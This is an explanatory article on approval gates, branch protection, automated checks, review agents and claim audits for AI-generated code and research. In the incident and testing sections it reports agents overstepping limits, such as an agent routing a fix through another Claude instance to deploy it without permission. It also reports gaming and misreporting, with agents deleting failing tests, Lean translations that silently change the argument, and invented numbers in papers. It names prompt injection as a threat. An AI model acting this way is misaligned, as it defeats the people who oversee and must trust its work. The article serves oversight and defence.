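# Human approval gates and separation of duties for AI-generated research and code

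## What an approval gate is and what it is meant to stop

An approval gate is a point in a workflow that an output cannot pass until it has passed stated checks and an authorised party has approved it. Software teams used such gates long before machines wrote much code. *Code review in the age of AI*, a 2025 article by the code-hosting company GitHub, traces the modern form to 2008, when the company introduced the pull request, a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is merged into the shared code. The article holds that the developer who merges the code is responsible for it, even when a model wrote part of it.

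AI agents now write code that people used to write. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by editing files, running programs and reading the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative, partly because the remaining lines include auto-generated files that no person typed either. Line counts are a fair measure of how much code there is to read, though Anthropic concedes that they are a poor measure of useful work.

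The number of changes has risen too. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows coding agents on his weblog, relays Anthropic's own figures of around 2,500 merges a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. The chart he reproduces peaks at 30,401 on 9 September, so the September figure describes the busiest days, not the average. GitHub's guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* (2026) reports that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent. That figure covers agents that help to review, so it doesn't show how many of the changes under review came from an agent.

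### A change to an evaluation script

Suppose a research team scores its language models with an evaluation script, a program that compares a model's answers with an answer key and prints the percentage correct. Someone notices that the script counts blank answers as correct and asks an agent to fix it. The agent copies the code onto a branch (a separate line of development), edits the script, adds a test that feeds it a blank answer, and saves the result. This saved version is called a revision. It has its own identifier, and any further edit produces a different revision. The agent then opens a pull request to merge its branch into the main one.

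The main branch doesn't change yet, because the team has switched on branch protection, the platform settings that block a merge until it satisfies certain rules. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the available rules, two of which form the core of the gate. The first rule requires automated checks to pass. An automated check is a test, scan, proof checker or other program whose result the gate requires. Here, the checks might be the project's test suite and a tool that searches the code for known kinds of mistake. The second rule requires a set number of approving reviews from people with the right permissions.

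After the checks pass, a colleague opens the pull request, looks at the diff (the old and new lines side by side), and presses "approve". This colleague is the approver, the named person whose recorded decision lets the output through. GitHub stores the state of the diff at that moment. If the team has chosen to dismiss stale approvals and the agent then adds another commit, even just to tidy a variable name, GitHub cancels the approval, which applied only to the earlier revision, and somebody must approve again. Once the pull request has a valid approval and a passing check, the merge goes ahead.

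A real record looks similar but has more steps. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a typical pull request at Bashi AI, a London financial-technology startup where Manji is technical lead. The change was 922 lines long, and all four of its commits had markers of agent work. After it passed the required check, a script updated the branch with the latest main code, which created a new revision. That revision received an approval. The check then passed again, and the lead's account merged the change 0.7 minutes later.

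### A paper with a headline result

Suppose the agent then runs the corrected script on two models and drafts a paper. Its main result is that a new training method raises the score by four points. The draft can also go through a gate. Programs check what they can, a named person approves the draft, and the group releases the paper. But these steps fit a paper less well than they fit the script.

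The team can test the script it ships, but no program has run on the sentences in its paper. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) separate three things that a code review can mostly treat as one. The claim is what the author states, the artefact is what a tool actually runs, such as a statistical script or a formal theorem, and the verdict is the tool's output. A well-tested tool gives a reliable verdict about the artefact, but that verdict doesn't show whether the artefact matches the claim. If the agent's script scored only 400 of the 500 test questions and the paper reports a gain on all 500, every check can pass while the headline claim is wrong.

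Code has this gap too, since a change can pass its tests without doing what its author was asked to do. The gap is wider in research, which usually has no test suite that defines what a claim requires.

The person's part moves as well. On the code path it comes near the end, as one decision about one revision. Eigner and colleagues place human decisions at four points:

- before the run, to state the claims and what would count as success;
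- after the tools have run, to settle how to read an ambiguous claim;
- after an audit has compared artefacts with claims, to decide what to do about each mismatch;
- at the end, to confirm the doubtful entries in a record of which decisions came from the human and which from the AI.

This is a proposal that they have tried on a small example, and nobody has yet shown that it works at volume.

A code platform can block a merge, but usually nothing blocks an author from uploading a manuscript, so a gate at the release step exists only if the research group sets one up and keeps to it. A team can also reverse a bad merge with another merge, while readers may already have cited a published number by the time anyone corrects it.

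The volume of AI-generated work also puts pressure on this path. Eigner and colleagues report that OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once in October 2026. About 42% of their main results came with a formalisation in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only when every step follows from the axioms. OpenAI warns in its release notes that some of the other results could have problems.

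### Errors, unauthorised changes and deliberate harm

People who defend approval gates often have different dangers in mind: honest errors, unauthorised changes, or deliberate harm by a person or an agent. A gate that works well against one of these can be nearly useless against another.

Automated checks are the main defence against honest errors. They run the same way on every change and catch broken code with little effort, and the approver looks for the errors they miss. GitHub's guide warns reviewers about code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, such as code that lacks a permission check on a path no test reaches. In the evaluation script, the fix might handle blank answers properly but also discard every answer that begins with a space. The agent wrote the new test from the same understanding of the task as the fix, so the test may well miss this error. A colleague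 who knows what the models' answers look like might notice it if they read the diff with the data in mind.

A change is unauthorised if nobody entitled to approve it has done so, even if the code is perfectly good. No test of the program's behaviour can replace that approval. The approver authorises the change by deciding to accept it, and branch protection closes the other routes into the shared code.

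Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes such a case in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. An agent that investigates production alerts had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it used Slack, the workplace chat service, to ask another Claude instance that could write code to push the fix. A human review gate caught the request. Clinton's lesson was to limit what an agent can reach and do, because its instructions had not been enough. A single incident that the company chose to publish is limited evidence, but it shows a gate stopping something that a test suite would probably have passed.

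Tying approval to a specific revision helps prevent both mistakes and sabotage. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives two reasons for this rule. Without it, a developer can add buggy code after approval that nobody reviews, and an attacker can deliberately add dangerous code just before the merge.

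Deliberate harm is the hardest case, because whoever intends it can prepare for the gate. Clinton's list of threats that Anthropic designs against includes an agent that an attacker has taken over, possibly by prompt injection (planting instructions in material the agent reads), and poisoned outside software that an agent accepts as trustworthy. A saboteur can write a change that passes the known tests, or can tamper with the tests. Agents sometimes tamper with tests even when no attacker is involved. GitHub reports that some agents, when their changes fail the checks, remove the failing tests or alter the test command so that it always reports success. In its guide, GitHub tells reviewers to block any change that weakens the checks until they have an explicit justification for it. In the running example, an agent that cannot get its blank-answer test to pass could delete the test, and the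 pull request would show a green tick.

Against a hostile author, the gate depends on an approver other than the author (separation of duties) and on settings the author cannot change. GitHub's documentation states that branch protection does not apply to repository administrators by default. Anyone with write permission can also set the result of a required check, unless the team has specified which application must report it. Organisations can close these gaps. UKHSA's *Branch protection rules*, the policy of the UK Health Security Agency, forbids any bypass of the pull request requirement and requires a new approval for the most recent push. The defaults give a reasonable defence against mistakes but very little against a malicious administrator or an agent that holds an administrator's credentials.

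### Before, during and after

A gate acts only just before release. If an agent sends confidential data to an outside server while running an experiment, the damage is done before there is a pull request to review. Preventing this requires controls during the work. According to Clinton, agents at Anthropic work on remote machines that can reach only listed destinations, and a central security log receives every tool call and every message between agents and raises alerts on odd behaviour. Such monitoring can interrupt an agent partway through a task.

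An audit happens after a change is approved, so it cannot stop that change. It can lead to a repair, and a team can use it to measure how often its gate produces false accepts, which are faulty outputs that a check or a person lets through. Anthropic requires strict human approval for some codebases. In others, agents review and approve changes, and people later audit a sample weighted towards the riskier ones. Clinton describes both arrangements as keeping humans in the loop, which is accurate, but under the second a person cannot refuse a change and may learn of it only after users have it.

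The approver at a gate no longer has to be a person. A review agent inspects another party's output and reports findings or a verdict. Some products stop there, such as the agents described in Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, which comment on pull requests but neither approve nor block them. Since 1 September 2026, GitHub's review agent has been able to submit an approval that counts towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths.

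### Whether somebody looked

According to Manji, an approval on GitHub records an account, a revision, a state and a time. An auditor can use these to confirm that the approval came before the merge and named the merged version, but not that anyone read the change. At Bashi AI, agents worked through people's accounts, so the record could not even establish whether a person had made the decision.

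There is some reason to suspect that many approvals involve little reading. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that customers told the company many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. These remarks are not a measurement, and Anthropic was launching a product to address the problem, but the complaint is consistent with the volume of pull requests.

The evidence therefore has to show whether a recorded approval means that somebody examined the change and could have refused it. Some practitioners think this is the wrong question. Osmani, Lunt and Wang, writing about the Claude Code team in a passage that Willison quoted on 16 October 2026, call "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy. They would ask what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, is the right one to catch it. This argument is strong for honest errors,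 which a good test may well catch better than a tired reader. It is much weaker where the gate is supposed to stop unauthorised changes, because neither a test nor an approval given without consideration can show that anyone with authority wanted the change.

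## Automated checks on AI-generated code

The checks that take the least time and compute usually run first on a change. The build and tests run the code, static analysis examines it without running it, and security scans check for known problems. On many teams, a review agent then comments on the change as a whole. These checks take different inputs, and passing each one means something different.

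### Build and tests

The build turns one revision of the source code into something that can run, using a description of the code's environment, such as the language version and the outside packages it relies on. A successful build establishes that the pieces fit together, but how many errors it rules out depends on the language. Most errors in Python, for example, appear only when the program runs.

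Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A pass shows that the tested revision gave the expected results on those inputs in that environment. It does not show that the program handles other inputs correctly or that the expected results were right.

The agent's blank-answer test is useful only if it fails on the old evaluation script, because a test that passes on both versions can't detect the fault. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues from open-source Python projects, applies this rule. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests for each problem. The first set fails before the fix and passes after it. The second passes both before and after, so it catches damage to the rest of the program. A team can apply the same rule by running the agent's new test against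 the old revision. Even if the blank-answer test meets this standard, it would miss the discarded answers that begin with a space.

### Patches that pass and still get refused

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often human reviewers would reject AI-generated code that passes automated tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. They maintained three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of the benchmark that engineers had screened for faulty tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models and said whether they would merge each one. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

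Because maintainers disagree with each other, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR scored the models relative to that rate. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the maintainers' pass rate was about 24 percentage points below the tests'.

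Maintainers rejected some patches for code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke something else or did not fix the issue, even though it had passed its tests. These rejections matter more for a gate because they reveal faults that the tests missed rather than differences of taste.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. An earlier, smaller METR comparison used 18 harder tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers.

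Automated tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited problems, and behaviour that the description never mentioned in 18.8%. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

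This audit does not invalidate METR's result, even though METR used the same benchmark. Tests that reject sound patches make the models' scores too low, but METR's result concerned patches that the tests had accepted.

Automated tests can be too weak to catch an incomplete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimated that about 30% of them were broken. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to a review in which agents assessed the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, and in 9.4% according to human engineers. Both reviews looked closely only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so the rest may include more weak tests.

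SWE-bench takes its tests from real pull requests, so they have the same origin as a team's own tests. If a team's tests wrongly reject a sound change, the agent has to try again and may make good code worse to fit the test. Only the later checks and the approver can stop a faulty change that passes the tests.

### Static analysis and security scans

A static analyser checks source code against a list of rules. Some rules concern style, and others catch likely mistakes, such as using a variable before giving it a value. The analyser covers every line, including lines that no test reaches. A clean report means that the code broke none of the rules, but the rules do not cover what the program is meant to do. If an evaluation script divided the number of correct answers by 400 when there were 500 questions, an analyser would accept the line as valid arithmetic.

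Agents introduce problems that a static analyser can find. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of follow-up fixes to agents' pull requests, cites earlier research in which 22.7% of the static-analysis issues that agents had introduced were still present in the latest version of the code. Either nobody ran an analyser on those changes, or its warnings did not block the merge. An analyser is part of the approval gate only if the team requires a clean result before merging.

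A dependency scanner looks up each outside package in a database of published vulnerabilities. A pass means only that the database listed no vulnerability in those versions at the time of the scan, so the same revision can fail later if a vulnerability has since been listed. A secret scanner searches the change for strings that look like passwords or access keys. Other tools trace data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a place where it could do harm, such as a database query. A missing permission check will often pass all of these scans, because general-purpose rules don't cover who may see what in a particular application.

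Later checks may not make up for a missing dependency scan. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the review agents used at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare's system removes lock files, which record the exact version of every outside package, from the diff so that the agents don't have to read thousands of routine lines. But if a change swaps a sound package version for a compromised one, the swap may be visible only in the lock file, and then the dependency scan has to catch it.

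### Review agents

A review agent receives the diff, the pull request description and usually access to the rest of the code. Unlike the earlier checks, it can compare the code with its stated purpose. It outputs a list of comments, so a "pass" means it reported nothing serious on that run. Another run on the same revision may produce a different list.

Anthropic reports figures for Claude Code Review, a product it sells and also uses on nearly all its own pull requests. The agents report findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but the company does not explain how they mark findings or how many they ignore. The figures also don't cover faults the agents missed, and a reviewer that commented only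 on glaring mistakes would also have few findings marked as incorrect.

Researchers need changes with known faults to count the bugs that a check misses. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, assembled 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and people found it only after the merge in the rest. The agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug. The researchers counted a success if one of the agent's top five findings matched the known bug.

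The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories. A reader could see the bug from the diff alone in 22.8% of those tasks, compared with 46.1% of the open-source tasks.

The agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. Just 8% of their steps involved running code, so they mostly judged the program by reading it.

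Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found much lower figures in *CR-Bench-v2*. They tested nine systems on 174 known defects in Python projects, and the best found about a third. Most of the difference may come from the systems, which used older or smaller models and simpler set-ups than those Yang and colleagues tested. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would badly overrate it as a safeguard, and readers could misread Anthropic's figure of less than 1% in the same way.

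Records from public projects also suggest that AI reviewers give wrong advice more often than Anthropic reports. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from agents and 56.5% of those from people. In a sample of 383 agent suggestions that developers had rejected, 28.7% were incorrect. That figure covers only rejected suggestions, and proposing replacement code is harder than pointing out a fault, but it is still hard to reconcile with an error rate below 1% across products in general.

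In 30 days, Cloudflare's agents completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes and produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. The company keeps the number of findings low by telling the agents what to leave out, such as theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions. It doesn't report how many findings were right or how many faults the agents missed. It says the security reviewer had the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but its own table lists 6,460 of the code-quality reviewer's 74,898 findings, or 8.6%, as critical. Cloudflare also says its agents struggle with bugs that depend on timing, with effects on other systems, and with judging whether a change suits the overall design.

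### The right revision, before the merge

Each automated check result applies only to the revision that was checked. Suppose the tests pass on an agent's fix, and the agent then renames a variable but misses one of the places that use it. The team would then be merging a revision that the tests never ran on. The gate therefore has to attach each result to a revision's identifier and require a new result when the revision changes.

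The main branch can also change. If a colleague renames the function that loads the answer key while the agent's branch still calls it by its old name, each change can pass the check on its own, but the combined code can crash. It therefore makes sense to bring the latest main code into the branch and run the check again on the result, as the script at Bashi AI did.

Review agents also need to recheck a change after it is modified. When a developer adds commits at Cloudflare, the system reviews the change again with access to its earlier findings, and it must repeat any that remain unfixed. If the new review produces several warnings that together suggest a risk, the system withdraws its earlier approval. Changes go through an average of 2.7 reviews.

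The review must also finish before the code reaches users. Claude Code Review takes around 20 minutes on average, according to Anthropic, and the median review at Cloudflare takes under four minutes. If a team lets code merge before a 20-minute review finishes, the agents may report a fault after it has already reached users.

A review that fails to complete can be recorded as one that found no problems. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, audited the records of 900 AI review sessions and found 14 that had timed out, crashed or returned unreadable output. The scoring had counted them as reviews with no findings. In an approval gate, the same mistake would let a change through without a completed review. It is safest to block a merge unless the check returns an explicit pass, and any script that performs merges must also recognize failures.

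### What reaches the person

Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. Automated checks catch 80 of the faulty ones and reject no sound ones. The approver then sees 920 outputs, of which 20 (2.2%) are faulty. If she catches half of those, she approves the other 10.

The table shows how this changes with the quality of the checks, provided that she always catches half of what she sees.

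| Faults the checks catch | Outputs she sees | Faults among them | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50 |
| 80 | 920 | 20 (2.2%) | 10 |
| 90 | 910 | 10 (1.1%) | 5 |
| 95 | 905 | 5 (0.6%) | 2.5 |

Better automated checks catch more faults, which makes faults rarer in the human reviewer's queue. Without checks, one output in 10 is faulty. If checks remove 80 of every 100 faulty outputs, one in 46 of those left is faulty, and if they remove 95, one in 181 is. People tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so the reviewer's catch rate may fall. If the checks improve from catching 80 to catching 85, but the reviewer goes from catching half of the remaining faults to catching a third, 10 faults escape in both cases.

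OpenAI's audits suggest it is optimistic to assume that checks reject no sound output. If the checks also sent back 90 of the 900 sound outputs, she would see 830 outputs, including the same 20 faulty ones. The same 10 faulty outputs would still escape, and the agents would have redone 90 pieces of good work.

A more serious assumption is that she catches half of the faults that the checks *missed*. She might catch 50 of the 100 if she read everything herself. The 20 that get past the checks could all be among those 50, so that none escape, or all be among the 50 she would miss, so that all 20 escape and her review adds nothing. The number that escape is the number of faulty outputs, times the share the checks miss, times the share *of those* that she also misses. That last share can't be calculated from catch rates measured separately for the checks and the person.

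Yang and colleagues found that their best agent was more likely to miss bugs that human reviewers had also missed. It missed 35.8% of those bugs, compared with 20.4% of the bugs that reviewers had caught. If code contained 100 bugs, of which people would catch 50 and miss 50, as in their benchmark, the agent would leave about 28 for the human approver. About 10 of these would be bugs that people catch and 18 would be bugs that people miss, so the approver would catch 10 of the 28, or 36%. If the agent's misses were unrelated to the approver's, the approver would catch 14, or 50%. This estimate assumes that the code's author fixes everything the agent finds, and it covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed.

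The same calculation applies when one agent writes code and another reviews it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family share training data and blind spots, so the second will often miss a fault that the first missed. A reviewer without a separate specification can also compare the code only with itself. The argument is theoretical, but the arrangement it warns about is common. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

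The evidence is less clear on whether using a different model as the reviewer helps. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-generated work. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another developer found 56.7%. But two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from its being a different model. The study is also small, has a single author, and relies on some records that Song could not verify. When Yang and colleagues pooled three reviews, three different models caught slightly fewer bugs than three runs of one model. Their pull requests go back to 2015, so this result doesn't settle whether a model tends to overlook its own mistakes. To settle that, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests (2026)*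 proposes planting known defects in realistic changes and comparing the same model, related models and independent models as reviewers.

Reviewers can also miss the same fault because they read the same misleading text. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was supposed to do, rather than what it did. An approver who relies on the same description can make the same mistake.

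## Checks and human decisions for AI-generated research results

A misleading description of a code change can fool both the review agent and the approver, but the tests have at least run on the code that the team will merge. A research group releases written claims, which no tool can run, so its checks run on a script, data file or formal theorem that an agent has prepared and that is meant to match the text. Eigner and colleagues note that a passing check certifies only this artefact, and somebody still has to find out whether it matches the author's claim.

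### A proof of something else

The gap is easiest to see in mathematics, because the proof assistant Lean checks the proof itself so reliably. Many formal proofs now come from autoformalisation, in which an AI translates written mathematics into a language such as Lean.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an OpenAI model a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The written proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 that product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. An author who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the written proof would publish the wrong argument.

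The same thing can happen in much more consequential work. OpenAI has announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and it has published Lean code alongside the paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code. For an equation whose solution depends on a given function F, one lemma in the paper bounds the solution and its first *m* derivatives by a constant times the size of F and its first *m* + 4 derivatives, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first *m* + 5 derivatives of F.

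The Lean proof assumes five extra derivatives, one more than the paper, because it uses a different argument. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about 1 + |k|, which uses up one derivative. The paper then has three left, which is enough because a sum of terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³ converges in two dimensions. The Lean proof instead applies a general lemma that requires four.

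The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F. A mathematician who cites the four-derivative bound is therefore relying on a statement that this Lean theorem does not establish. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the headline theorem, but they argue that it gives no assurance about the written argument. They also found a later estimate with a different bound and method. They describe the manual comparison as delicate and very slow. They also used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found each mismatch in a little over three minutes, but their prompt had specified which estimate to examine.

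These mismatches arise because an agent revises its translation of the written argument until Lean accepts it. Lean checks that the code proves the formal theorem, but no step in this loop checks whether the code follows the written argument. If that argument is wrong, the agent can get Lean to accept the code only by departing from it.

A formal statement can also differ in meaning from the text it translates. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the least n for which some equation has no solution, but the equation has a solution for every n, so the number doesn't exist. Lean's standard function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function will therefore set the missing number to 0, and Lean will accept proofs of theorems about it.

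Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always tell whether anything fits a definition of this kind. The problem is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Eigner and colleagues infer from this that a human must stay in the process. The theorem doesn't quite support that inference, because it rules out a method that works for every text, and there is no reason to think people have such a method either. A better reason to involve the author is that she knows, or can decide, what she meant by an ambiguous sentence.

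### An experiment that runs another method

Experiments have the same problem but lack a strict verdict. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present a system of agents that takes a research idea, runs experiments on it and writes a paper. They score such systems with AI graders, which are told to read what each algorithm does and ignore its label. The instructions list common cases in which the label is wrong.

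One case involves dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time, passing each input through the network several times and averaging the predictions. Some agents write code that is labeled Monte Carlo dropout but turns dropout off at test time. Every pass then gives the same prediction, so the average is the same as the prediction from ordinary dropout. The program runs without error and outputs a plausible number for each method. A paper based on these results might report that Monte Carlo dropout makes no difference, even though the experiment compared ordinary dropout with itself.

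A test suite would catch this only if it checked that repeated passes differ. Otherwise, someone who knows the method has to read the code, because the problem can't be detected from the paper alone.

### Freezing the claim and auditing the match

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure that brings these mismatches to a person's attention. It starts with a list of claims in the author's words, and nobody may change the list once the tools start to run. Several tools then check each claim. An agent writes a new formulation for each tool directly from the list. It never translates one tool's code into another's, because a misreading would then spread to all the tools and make their agreement worthless.

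A tool qualifies only if it meets five conditions:

- its documentation defines what its verdicts mean;
- it has a record of validation;
- it has version numbers, so that others can repeat a run;
- an agent can read its complete output, including warnings and failures;
- its users know what its verdicts rest on, such as formal proof, exact arithmetic or numerical calculation within a stated tolerance.

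The set should include tools that base their verdicts on different grounds, in the hope that they fail in different cases. Eigner and colleagues call this a design assumption and point out that independently written programs are known to fail in the same cases.

An audit then compares artefacts with claims. The auditor may be another AI, but it sees only the frozen claims, the source text and the finished artefacts, so it can't adopt the reasoning of whoever built them. It describes each artefact in a plain sentence. For the evaluation script in the running example, that sentence might be "the script scores questions 1 to 400", which conflicts with a claim about all 500. The auditor also changes one item at a time and reruns the check. If it changes the answer key for question 450 and the score stays the same, the script never used that question.

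Ten acts require human approval. They include replacing a claim with an easier one, adding an assumption without disclosing it, loosening a tolerance, reporting "verified" when the code has only compiled, and silently repairing the author's argument, as happened with the false factorisation.

The auditor logs every mismatch with a severity. A mismatch is critical if the statement has changed or if a report of success would be false, and it stops the audit until a person decides what to do. The missing 100 questions would count as critical. Each claim ends with one of five verdicts:

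- *faithful*: the auditor found no difference between the artefact and the claim;
- *proof changed*: the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's;
- *statement changed*: the artefact establishes something else;
- *undecided*: nobody can establish whether the two match, for instance because the claim is ambiguous;
- *not proven*: a faithful attempt failed, and the auditor lists the gaps.

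If several apply, the auditor reports the worst. "Statement changed" ranks worst, because readers would mistake the result for an answer to the author's question.

### Four decisions for a person

The framework limits the researcher's role to four points. Before the run, she states the claim and what would count as success, for example that the new training method raises the score by four points on all 500 questions. She can also decide questions of interpretation that she doesn't want to leave to a default rule, such as whether a blank answer counts as wrong.

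The tools may run unattended after that. A published rule settles each remaining ambiguity before any tool starts, so the agent can't choose the reading that is easiest to confirm. If one reading could be true and another false, the agent checks each as a separate claim. If a tool is unavailable, the run stops, and the agent is not allowed to look for a workaround.

The researcher makes her second decision after the tools finish. She reviews the readings the run used, the claims it split, and any artefact whose plain-language version only partly matches the claim. If a reading isn't what she meant, she restates the claim and starts a new run, and the old run stays on record.

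She makes her third decision after the audit. For each open mismatch, she can order a faithful retry, accept the mismatch with a label, approve an amended claim or stop with a negative verdict. For the evaluation script, she would either run the missing 100 questions or rewrite the headline to cover only 400. Only she can decide which result the paper should claim, although an agent could make either change in seconds.

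At the end, the researcher accepts or rejects the verdicts, decides what to change in the paper, and confirms doubtful entries in a record of who made each decision. The record quotes her words and counts the turns in which she or the AI changed the next technical step, the scope or the conditions for success. It gives no overall percentage of AI work because nobody can weigh one conceptual correction against thousands of lines of generated code. It also doesn't determine who should count as an author.

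Because nobody can read every artefact in a large batch, the framework directs attention to claims with a split reading, a partial match, disagreement between tools or a critical mismatch. If every tool misread a claim in the same way, none of these signs would appear. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which is greater in their own set-up because one AI writes both the audit and the formulations for all the tools.

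They tried only the tool stage, on two short claims. One was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Lean all confirmed it. MATLAB's proof split the numbers into six cases, and only a code comment justified the split. The plain-language version of the artefact exposed this unchecked step.

The other claim was that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The agent noticed that 0.37 could be exact or rounded and tested both readings. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Wolfram and Lean refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB could not settle either. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on which reading its author meant.

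The three tools took about a minute and a half in total. The trial shows that the agent can split an ambiguous claim without favouring one reading. But the AI had proposed both claims, and nobody ran the audit or compiled the record of decisions. Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mismatches the procedure finds or how much of a researcher's time it takes.

### A registry of measured values

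AutoResearchClaw automates a narrower check, comparing the numbers in a paper with those the experiments produced. While the experiments run, the system builds a registry of every measured value, with averages and spreads for each experimental condition. The code under test reports its results through a measuring program it can't modify, and it has no network access during the experiment, so it can't download ready-made results.

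The writing agent receives tables filled from the registry, which it can read but not change. After the agent finishes the draft, a program extracts every number from the text and checks each one against the values for the relevant condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the whole document is rejected. In other sections, the program replaces the unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

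Liu and colleagues tested this mechanism with an ablation, which removes one component to see what changes. They ran the system without human input on ten machine-learning topics, three times per configuration, and kept the best paper on each topic. A score of at least 5 out of 10 counted as acceptance. Of the 10 papers, 3 were accepted with verification and 5 without it, but a manual inspection found that 3 of those 5 contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

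Only 2 of the accepted papers were therefore free of invented numbers, compared with 3 from the full system. A difference of one or two papers could easily be due to chance. The average score is more informative because it hardly changed, from 5.62 with verification to 5.48 without. A group that judged its papers by such scores would have had no warning that some results were invented.

The registry cannot verify that a paper describes a genuine number correctly. If a script scores 400 questions when the paper claims 500, the scores are still real measurements. Liu and colleagues describe a failure of this type in a study meant to compare eight methods of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data. All eight methods reported exactly zero error in their estimates and zero variation. These zeros passed the numerical check because they were real outputs, but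 they couldn't show which method was best. Another automated check had detected that the conditions were identical and issued a warning, but the run continued. As with a static analyser on code, the warning could protect the result only if it blocked the next step.

The system does stop when it has no usable measurement to report. In a separate experiment of 70 runs, 13 failed to produce a valid paper, and 11 of those ended at the drafting stage for this reason. Some of these failures came from a missing software package or a dataset that wouldn't load, so a stopped run doesn't mean the research idea was bad.

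The system checks references separately. It looks up each reference's permanent identifier, searches for its title in a catalogue of publications, and then tries the preprint server arXiv and the search service Semantic Scholar. A language model judges whether the work is relevant and sorts references into verified, suspicious and hallucinated, and the system removes the hallucinated ones. This establishes that a cited work exists and is roughly on topic, but not that it supports the sentence that cites it. Removing a reference can also leave the unsupported sentence in place. An audit of 20 finished papers found a few places where a citation had disappeared and nobody had repaired the text.

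### Which human input gave better papers

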